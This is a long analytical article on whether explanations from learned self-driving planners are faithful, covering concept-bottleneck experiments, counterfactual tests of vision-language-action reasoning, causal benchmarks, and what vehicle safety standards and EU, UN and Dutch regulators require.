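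However, rounding can make a model less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete and that a model restricted to such a list may be too inaccurate to use. Some leakage can then be benign, if training also keeps the decision accurate when someone replaces all the scores with correct ones. This applies strongly to driving, because a planner that received only the presence of a vehicle ahead, and not its distance, could not choose a stopping point. Espinosa Zarlenga also observes that an incomplete list cannot fully explain a decision even in a model without leakage. That is fair, but leakage is harder for an engineer to notice than an omission from a short list, because the missing information is inside a score that has a familiar name and looks complete.

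### CW-Net: a bottleneck inside a robotaxi's planner

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) brought this idea to a real car. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built it around one of Motional's experimental planners and published the study in Nature in September 2026. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, an earlier preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), describes the method and gives detailed figures.

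The original planner summarises the scene in an internal vector $h$, and its last layer, the reward layer, uses that vector to score possible paths. CW-Net replaces this layer with two new parts:

$$\text{before: } r=R(h)\qquad\qquad \text{after: } \hat c=C(h),\quad r=R'(\hat c)$$

The concept classifier $C$ computes scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the new reward layer $R'$ uses only those scores. Kenny and colleagues froze the rest of the planner and trained the new parts to recognise the concepts while reproducing the original planner's decisions. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

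This planner receives a list of detected objects from separate perception software, not raw camera images. CW-Net therefore explains only what happens after perception. If the perception software missed a van, no concept in the planner could reveal that the van was there. The method does not require object lists, so engineers could attach the same two parts to the latent vector of a camera-based planner such as SMTS. But concepts might be harder to recognise there, because the planner would also have to learn what a cyclist looks like.

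Replacing the reward layer changed the planner's driving scores by less than 1%. The concept classifier's results in the preprint were much weaker, with an accuracy of 54%. When it reported a concept, the label agreed 23% of the time (its precision), and it detected 77% of the concepts that were present (its recall).

If all three figures describe the same set of yes-or-no judgements, a concept would be present in about 16 out of 100 judgements. The classifier would find about 13 of these and raise about 42 false alarms. A classifier that always answered "absent" would be right about 84 times, but it would be useless as an explanation. The figures may instead be averages over separate concepts, in which case the classifier could be far more reliable on some common concepts than it is on average.

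We would expect leakage to produce poor concept accuracy with almost unchanged driving. The new reward layer can work as long as the scores preserve whatever information the old layer used, even if they don't match the concepts they are named after. Alternatively, most driving may be so routine that wrong concepts barely affect the benchmark results, or the reward layer may correct for a classifier that produces too many false positives in a consistent way. Giving the reward layer the correct concept labels would help distinguish these explanations. If driving got much worse, the scores must have carried information that the labels do not. Retraining CW-Net on shuffled labels would be a second test.

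### Parked vehicles, a cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a test car with a safety driver, who could see the active concepts while the car drove. Accounts differ on where the tests took place. The preprint describes a closed course or private lot, and MIT News also describes a private track. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes that the car collected data on a private test track and on public roads around Las Vegas. Tomov works at Motional and is one of the study's two senior authors, so this account is hard to dismiss. MIT News mentions the Las Vegas roads only as the source of the driving situations in a later online study. Most likely, the three cases with a safety driver happened on private ground and the public roads supplied recordings.

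The first case, which involved parked vehicles, used a different version of the system. The concept classifier ran alongside the original planner only as a probe, so its scores did not affect the path. The case is therefore evidence that such a display can inform a driver, but not that the named concept caused the car's behaviour.

In the second case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no stopped vehicle. Tomov describes this as a hallucination by the planner, based on its past training.

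Removing the cone required no access to the network and showed that the cone was not necessary for the stop. CW-Net suggested a specific alternative cause, a stopped vehicle. How much we should trust this suggestion depends on what the score represents. The classifier has low precision, so a false report of a stopped vehicle is unsurprising. In an ordinary probe we could attribute the error to the classifier and ignore it, but in the full version of CW-Net the reward layer uses the score, so the error can itself contribute to the stop. The score might also have risen for a reason unrelated to vehicles, for instance because the place resembled others where cars in the training data had stopped. Holding the score at its usual value for an empty road and checking whether the car then drove on would show whether the score mattered, but not whether "stopped vehicle" was the right name for it.

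In the third case, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The explanations indicated that it had not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over when it got too close. Tomov writes that the car's other software had detected the cyclist correctly, but that the experimental planner did not base its decisions on that detection. After noticing this, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

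The missing concept was useful here, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier misses almost a quarter of the concepts present, so it will sometimes fail to report a cyclist that the planner has taken into account. The researchers' follow-up analysis confirmed that the backup system had done the braking. Without that analysis, the driver could not have known whether the planner had ignored the cyclist or the classifier had failed to report it.

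### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner's final layer takes only the concept scores as input. The planner's choice therefore cannot change unless at least one score changes. The claim is true by construction and needs no experiment, which is an advantage over a probe or a heat map.

But it covers only one step. It does not guarantee that a score represents what its name suggests, since that depends on the classifier and on leakage. It also doesn't explain why a score is high. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" might be high because of an object in the perception software's list or because of a habit learned in training, and the reward layer would treat both the same way.

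It also does not cover the car as a whole. In the cyclist case, the car braked because a separate system overrode the planner, not because of any concept in CW-Net. This contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the system can report which one. The explanation was faithful to the path the planner chose, but the car did not follow that path. To explain what a passenger feels, a display would also have to show which system is in control. Production cars usually have several layers that can override a learned planner, so this problem is not limited to one prototype.

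In an online study, 120 participants judged recorded driving situations. Their mean rating of agreement with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. MIT News also reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what the car would do.

The effect is large for such a simple display, and it supports the study's main claim about people's understanding. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a confident but false explanation might also have led participants to change their first guess. Correct predictions about a few selected situations also may not carry over to ordinary driving, where false alarms would be more frequent. Showing a comparison group concepts from other scenes would reveal how much of the change depended on the explanations being correct.

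### Three ways to attach language to driving

A planner that gives its reasons as named concepts can use only the concepts someone thought to include, while one that gives them in language can describe a van half on the pavement with its hazard lights on, even if none of those details was labelled in advance. Using language also makes it much easier for the planner to produce an explanation that has nothing to do with its decision.

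LingoQA, a benchmark that researchers at Wayve introduced in 2023, is useful for measuring whether a model understands traffic. It contains short driving videos with questions about the scene and about what the car is doing and why, and it scores a model's answers by how well they agree with people's answers. A human drove the car in the video, so a correct answer explains that driver's behaviour, and a model can do well without planning a path. A high score is therefore not evidence that a planner's explanations describe its own decisions.

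Hint-AD, a system from 2024, ties the text to the planner's internal state by giving its language module the intermediate outputs of a planner such as UniAD, including detected objects, forecasts and the planned path, rather than the images alone. Extra training tasks require the text to agree with those outputs, for example on how many objects the planner has detected. If UniAD missed the van, Hint-AD's text should then omit it too, whereas a separate model given the same image would probably mention it. This makes the text a better report of what the planner has decoded. As with decoded scenes, however, the planner may not use what its other branches decode. The text also can't have caused the path, because it is never fed back into the planner.

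NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action model, reverses the order by generating a single sentence, called a chain of causation, before it plans. The sentence might be "Slow down because the van ahead has stopped". A second network then turns random noise into a path in several steps, guided by the language model's internal vectors, which by then also encode the sentence.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways that models connect reasoning and action. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with codes for movements, so every code can depend on the words before it. ORION generates questions and answers about the scene, but its planner receives one special vector from the language model, not the text. OmniDrive also generates text,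 but its planning network does not depend on it.

In all of these models the path can also depend on the images, the car's motion and the route, so the text is not a bottleneck. The planner can bypass it, as with the side channels that Espinosa Zarlenga describes in some concept models, and how much it relies on the text or the other inputs depends on training. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that a model trained with written reasoning may drive better without its reasoning being faithful. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, likewise distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision.

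### Rewriting the reason and watching the path

Manalu and colleagues tested four models by letting each one generate its reasoning, replacing or editing that text, and having the model plan a path from the altered text and the same images. If the path depends on the reasoning, changing "stop for the pedestrian" to "continue, the way is clear" should make the car continue.

A model might react to any change in wording, so the researchers also rewrote each text without changing its meaning. If $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the original text, $a_T$ the path after edit $T$, and $D$ the average distance between two paths, the effect of the edit is

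$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{self}})$$

For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras. The table gives the effects in metres. AutoVLA appears twice because they tested it on two datasets, DriveLM (which uses scenes from nuScenes) and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
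|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was missing than when its meaning changed. For ORION, changing the decision stated in the text moved the path no further than paraphrasing the text did. This fits ORION's design, in which the text can reach the planner only through one vector. The larger effect of missing text doesn't show that the models use its meaning. They always had text in that position during training, so an empty space or a row of full stops is an unusual input. It may disturb the path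 in the same way as an oversized edit to a latent feature.

By contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's sentence had almost no effect, but each of the three changes to its meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. We would expect this if the content of the sentence contributes to the plan.

Manalu and colleagues still call the connection weak, because even the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is somewhat harsh. A car without cameras can see neither the road nor other vehicles, so its path may change far more than any sensible change of decision would require. It would be better to compare the effect with the change that the new text calls for. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 40 m in four seconds, or 20 m if it brakes evenly to a stop, so following an edit from "keep going" to "stop" would move the end of the path by 20 m. For Alpamayo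 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 m on average. Many of the edits concerned small sideways movements, for which two metres would be plenty, so the average probably combines scenes where the path followed the edit with scenes where it barely changed. The measure also ignores direction, so a path that moved the wrong way would count just as much.

Other evidence on Alpamayo 1.5 appears to conflict. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's reasoning with texts that recommended incompatible manoeuvres, and the planned path did not change, whichever inputs they masked. But they tested a single scene and present the result only as proof that this can happen. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports results from VLADriveBench, a study that intervened on the reasoning of ORION and two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. Alpamayo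 1.5's reasoning affected its actions, while ORION's accompanied its actions without affecting them. Manalu and colleagues' results from recorded driving agree with VLADriveBench about both models. On balance, the evidence suggests that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influences its driving on average but may have no influence in a particular scene.

Further training may have strengthened this influence. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 have the same architecture, but the version of R1 they ran had learned only from examples, while 1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. R1 responded to rewritten decisions but hardly to the other two changes of meaning. Reinforcement learning is a reasonable guess at the cause of the difference between the models, but comparing a single pair can't confirm it.

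### Stated left, driven right

A sentence can influence the planned path and still describe it wrongly. Manalu and colleagues therefore took the unedited outputs whose text described a definite move to the left or right, and checked which side the planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median sideways gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
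| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the test may understate how well their statements about direction match their paths. The statements often describe a small movement, such as nudging right to pass a stopped truck, and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still end up to the left of where it was pointing. AutoVLA's paths were about seven metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements concerned turns at junctions, where a bend in the road matters less. Measuring the path against the centre of the lane would show how much of the disagreement comes from bends in the road.

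The match between AutoVLA's statements and its paths is also less reassuring than it looks, because changing the statements' meaning barely changes the paths. A likely reason is that AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can each follow from it and agree without either causing the other. The route was readable from SMTS's features for the same reason.

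A faithful explanation has to describe the path accurately and help to produce it. AutoVLA's text describes the path but has little effect on it, while Alpamayo 1.5's text helps to produce the path but may describe it badly.

### Removing the object named in the reason

Editing the text does not show whether the reason refers to anything in the scene. In a further experiment, Manalu and colleagues identified the object named in each model's reason, erased it from the camera images, and had the model generate new text and a new path. They used an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, corrected the object outlines by hand, and discarded edits that left visible traces. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

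After the edit, the new text never mentioned the removed object, so the models were not simply repeating phrases that suit a typical street. The paths, however, did not always change to match the text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first proposed to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side. With the truck removed, it proposed to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. The researchers found several such contradictions by inspection but did not report a rate, so we can't tell whether they are common.

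The experiment is a stricter version of Panda and colleagues' object removals because it removes only the object that the model's explanation gave as the cause. If that object was the real cause, removing it should change the path unless something else in the scene requires the same manoeuvre. For example, if the car would also stop for a red light, removing the van won't change its path, and the explanation that named the van was incomplete rather than false.

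### Knowing the cause and acting on it

Chembu and colleagues tested whether models can identify which objects matter. They labelled the visible objects in nuScenes scenes as active, dormant or distractors. For example, when a car proceeds at a green light, the light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing is dormant, since one step would make the pedestrian relevant. A parked car on the far side is a distractor. From these labels they produced 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

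Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, drafted the causal labels, and human reviewers had to correct them in 46% of the scenes. Most corrections changed an object's causal status, typically because the model had labelled a distractor as a cause. Driving models may well have the same tendency to cite whatever is conspicuous as the cause when they generate explanations.

Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model without driving-specific training, scored highest of the 13 models, with 70.6% of the questions correct, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which builds on a model from the same family, scored 36.9%. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain a score below chance on mostly yes-or-no questions. The researchers counted any answer they could not parse as wrong, and a model trained to produce one particular kind of sentence may be bad at answering "yes" or "no".

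Chembu and colleagues also report that how well a model answers questions is unrelated to how well it drives, with a correlation of −0.1 between question accuracy and path error across the 13 models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The correlation also compares different models, so it cannot show whether a model's reasoning affects its own path.

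In a more relevant test of paths, they described a change to a scene in words, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. Most models kept close to the original path, swerved wildly or defaulted to stopping. The planned paths were on average 4.5 m from the reference path when a change was described, compared with 3.7 m for ordinary scenes. Software generated the references, and another response might have been equally safe, but a path that hardly changes when the light turns red is wrong under any reference. A model can therefore answer a question about a red light correctly and still plan to drive through it.

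### Training and checking for agreement

Researchers can reward a model for making its text and path agree, but Gammelli and Pavone argue that this is necessary, not sufficient. The final sentence might match the path while the steps before it contradict each other or describe things that are not in the scene. When they had people evaluate the reasoning of a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently come with a better path. Their training method improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method of aligning text with action and by 18% over training on path error alone, while driving performance remained competitive. The 4% gain is small, which suggests either that existing methods already achieve most of the faithfulness being measured or that the rest is hard to train.

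Agreement between text and path is easier to check than faithfulness, and *Drive the Thoughts* investigates checking agreement while the car is driving. Such a monitor could detect a plan to accelerate when the text describes a stop, but it would miss text that attributes a stop to the van when the car stopped only because a faulty speed reading shortened the planned path.

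## What safety standards and vehicle regulators ask about a model's inner workings

A faithful explanation of a planner's decisions would be especially useful to the people who decide whether a car may use public roads. Manufacturers increasingly present them with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standards and laws that shape safety cases contain detailed requirements on hazard analysis, testing and management, but very little about why a learned planner chooses one path over another.

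### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for any stationary vehicle in its lane on streets with a 50 km/h limit". The evidence might be 1,000 test runs in which the car stopped for a parked vehicle every time. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence is enough to support the claim.

In this example, 1,000 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the car fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of that many successes is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3/1,000. A fleet that meets 10,000 stopped vehicles a day could therefore still fail to stop for 30 of them.

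The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of what the car will meet. A manufacturer would therefore break the claim into smaller ones, each needing its own evidence: that the tests covered the relevant vehicles, speeds and weather, that the simulator used for some runs agrees with the test track, that the cars on sale run the tested software, and that a separate emergency brake works if the planner fails. A reviewer then looks for gaps, such as a set of tests in which every van was white. Evidence about the planner's features might help close that gap if it reliably showed that the planner responds to vehicles and not to white paint.

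### What four engineering standards require

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It would cover a memory fault that corrupts the speed reading as the car approaches a van. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. For the most serious hazards, they have to trace each safety requirement through the software's design to its code and tests, and measure how much of the code the tests run.

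The 2018 edition has no requirements specific to machine learning, and its methods are poorly suited to learned planners. The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and processing a single image can run nearly all of it. Tests can therefore cover almost every line and still reveal little about the learned weights, which determine whether the car brakes.

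ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed, such as a planner that doesn't brake because low sun hides the van. Developers search for conditions that trigger these hazards, test the car in them, and argue that the remaining risk, including from situations nobody has thought of, is acceptably low. Finding a triggering condition partly explains a failure, but engineers can find one by changing the scene and watching the car, as the CW-Net researchers did when they removed the traffic cone. The standard discusses machine learning in an annex that offers guidance but sets no requirements.

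ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on the other two ISO standards. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its training and test data, analyse the causes of its errors, argue that it is safe enough, and keep monitoring it after release. Explainability has a clearer role than in the other two standards. It is one of several properties that can matter for safety, along with robustness and the ability to generalise, but the developer determines which properties a given system needs. A manufacturer that can show through test results alone that its system meets the safety requirements does not have to explain individual decisions.

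UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition dates from 2023, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address, including machine learning and its training data. It also requires independent assessment and measurements after release that could show the safety case is wrong. It sets no pass mark for driving performance and prescribes no technology. An assessor might reject an argument that leaves a learned planner unexplained, but might also accept one based on well-chosen scenarios and a long record of safe driving.

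All four standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### European and UN rules for driverless cars

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving cars that drive without a responsible human driver. Approval originally covered only small production series, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, its procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It also reviews the design and hazard analysis, checks whether any simulations are credible, and has the car tested in set scenarios on a track and on public roads. After release, the manufacturer must report on how safely the cars perform.

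The manufacturer also has to describe the system's functions and control strategies. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring an explanation of the planner, but a general description can leave individual decisions unexplained. GTRS, for example, could be accurately described as scoring thousands of candidate trajectories and following the highest-scoring one, but an investigator would still not know why the car failed to stop for a particular van.

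The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but this duty doesn't apply directly to cars covered by the EU's type-approval laws. The Act only obliges the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the 2022 regulation responds to the opacity of automated driving in three ways. It limits each system to an operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions in which the system may drive. It uses scenarios to test the car's overall behaviour instead of the mechanisms of specific components. It also relies on road tests and surveillance after release, which blurs the boundary between testing a car and deploying it. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainties, and that the public become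 subjects in a continuing experiment.

The second point matters most for interpretability, because a test of overall behaviour cannot distinguish between two planners that stop equally often behind vans, even if one responds to the van and the other to a shadow that usually accompanies it. The difference would appear only when the shadow was missing. However, Eriksson extends the idea of opacity to behaviour that emerges when a car interacts with an open environment, and explaining the network alone would not remove this kind of opacity. Even a complete list of named features would not show how cyclists react to a car that brakes unusually early. Some testing after release therefore seems unavoidable, though this does not settle how much uncertainty a regulator should accept beforehand.

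The newer UN rules also rely on safety cases and monitoring. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. It takes effect on a date given in its text, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The other version, a global technical regulation, takes effect through each country's own rule-making, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

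The global version has four main requirements, summarised in *ADS* (2026) by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum. Manufacturers must run a safety management system; test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; document a safety case; and monitor and report on the cars after release. Under the general standard, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Sidley notes that the draft relied on this kind of assurance rather than explicit performance figures.

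These main demands, in both the EU and UN rules, do not include a requirement that a model's decisions be explainable. More specific expectations might appear in guidance that a UN working party has been drafting. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is meant to clarify what evidence the rules require and help authorities apply them consistently. An earlier draft resolution from 2023, which UNECE also summarises, recommended that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that software updates not significantly change certified functions without a new certification. Both recommendations concern what the system does after training or an update, and a manufacturer could follow them without knowing what any feature represents.

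The UN rules could spread this approach well beyond Europe. In January 2026, the US representative announced plans to publish the draft for public comment, and the Chinese representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft with more detailed provisions. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), written by a lawyer in Britain, describes the UN rules as technology-neutral and performance-based. Technology-neutral rules apply equally to modular pipelines and end-to-end models, so they don't compensate for the intermediate results that investigators lose when a manufacturer switches to an end-to-end model.

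### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

A safety case for driver assistance can rely on the driver to correct the system's mistakes. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, which can handle many driving tasks on city streets and other roads. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over immediately, and sensors check whether their eyes are on the road.

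Ordinary EU rules allow such hands-free systems only on motorways, so RDW used an exemption procedure in Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, although other countries could recognise it. An EU-wide approval needs a vote by the member states in a committee that meets behind closed doors. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that this vote would in effect set policy for the whole industry. If the member states authorise Tesla's system, Article 40 requires the Commission to propose matching changes to UN Regulation 171, the general rule for such driver assistance.

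RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the evidence RDW used. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs itself and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system, compared these test cars with recent Teslas that lacked it, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. After approval, it required monthly instead of yearly reports. The explanation, published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, adds that nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

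The testing was substantial, but 24 million km without an incident only rules out, at 95% confidence, rates above about one per 8 million km, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 test runs. The Netherlands has roughly one road death per 200 million vehicle-kilometres, so the distance is too short to show whether the system makes fatal crashes more or less common. RDW does not define a relevant incident or make clear whether the system was switched on for the whole distance. Because drivers were supervising, the record reflects the combined performance of the system and the driver.

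ETSC had already sent RDW nine questions in April (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping technology that EU law already requires. It also asked how the car checks that a driver's hands are free, whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would rely on the system too much after months of use. US investigators had just linked such overreliance to two fatal crashes.

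None of the nine questions concerned how the model reaches its decisions. The closest was about an American investigation into whether the US version fails to detect when glare or something else impairs its cameras, or fails to warn the driver. This matters because a plausible path doesn't prove that a planner is receiving usable images. When the planner VAD was given blank images, its average path error barely grew. RDW says the American and European software versions are not directly comparable. ETSC acknowledges the difference but still considers the American findings relevant.

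In June, ETSC urged national ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval yet. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) points out that Europe has no independent body like the US National Transportation Safety Board to investigate such systems in service. It also argues that authorities should treat crashes involving these systems more like aviation incidents, because a software fault affects every car that runs it.

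### Secret test data and the vote in December

The test results remain secret. *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, a Reuters report published in August 2026, describes emails in which Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep documents about the review confidential. In one exchange, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document and withheld further information until the matter was clear. RDW told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and had not withheld information at Tesla's request, but it did not explain how details of its tests could reveal such secrets. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on European rules for automated driving, saw no reason RDW could not publish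 the details.

The secrecy makes it hard to check RDW's conclusion. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", while in June it called it "at least as safe". Both times, it cited continuous monitoring of the driver as the reason. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, defending the approval: "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Without seeing the tests, outsiders can't rule out that RDW gave in to this pressure, though the pressure alone doesn't prove that it did.

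Tesla's published statistics are a poor substitute for RDW's data. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that independent researchers described figures Tesla gave to Dutch and Swedish regulators as misleading marketing. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2026), the Dutch minister told parliament that RDW had not based its approval on those figures. Norway's road authority reviewed data from RDW and told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than the RDW data do.

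Tesla later released European figures, reported in Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Drawing on more than 100 million km of driving, the company reported 12 collisions with the system in use in five countries between April and August, compared with 627 involving manually driven vehicles. These counts are hard to interpret without the distance driven in each mode. Even rates per kilometre could mislead if drivers switch the system on mainly where driving is easy.

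Political support for the system has grown since Tesla changed it. In November, RDW approved a cut in how far the car may exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany's transport minister had backed EU approval in October, and on 4 December France, previously one of the most vocal critics, said it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

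The draft agenda for the member states' meeting on 15 December lists a "possible vote" on Tesla's assisted-driving system. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. Twelve countries with about 28.7% of the population had approved the system nationally by late November, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. France would add about 15 percentage points, so approval would still depend on other large countries. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals.

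Almost nothing is public about what evidence, if any, RDW has on the model's internals. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its American software described the part that drives on city streets as a single end-to-end neural network, but RDW's two public explanations describe neither the European version's design nor how it chooses a path. RDW may have received this information in confidence. The changes that helped persuade France concerned speed, driver monitoring and the system's name, all of which regulators can check without examining the network's internals.

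## Whether explanations can carry weight in the safety case

EU and UN rules allow a regulator to approve a car without knowing why its planner chooses one path over another. Whether an explanation would improve that decision depends on how reliable it is and what people use it for. A feature whose label is too imprecise to justify putting a car on the road may still help an engineer find a fault.

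### Four uses and what each depends on

During development, engineers can look for features that respond to the wrong thing, such as the shadow under a van, and correct the training data. Before release, a manufacturer can cite features in its safety case as evidence that the car stops for every kind of vehicle. While the car is driving, a monitor can read the features and warn a driver or apply the brakes. After a crash, investigators can examine the recorded features to find out why the car did not stop.

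Two reviews argue that explanations make driving safer in most of these ways. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, sort the methods into five groups: interpretable designs, simpler models that imitate the original, monitors, explanations produced alongside the driving, and tools for validation. They conclude that explainability is essential for safe and trustworthy AI in cars. This conclusion follows partly from the requirements they started with. They found no published requirements for AI in driving, so they used general lists from the European Commission and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the American list already includes "explainable and interpretable".

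*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) says that explanations help people take control, correct faults, defend against attacks, adapt the system to new situations and comply with regulation. The paper supports these claims with three case studies and two small experiments, none of which measured whether explanations prevent crashes.

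The full argument for relying on explanations has five premises:

1. Road testing leaves rare but serious failures undiscovered.
2. A feature that people named by looking at common scenes keeps its meaning in rare ones.
3. The named features account for enough of the planner's decision.
4. Someone, or some piece of software, can act on the reading in time.
5. Acting on it lowers the risk, despite false alarms and misplaced trust.

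Few uses need all five.

| Use | Road tests miss failures | Names hold in rare scenes | Named features cover the decision | Time to act | Acting lowers risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | No | No | No | No | Yes, but engineers can test each fix |
| Evidence for release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Monitor during driving | Yes | Yes | For the dangers it should catch | Yes | Yes |
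| Investigation after a crash | No | For that scene | For that decision | No | No |

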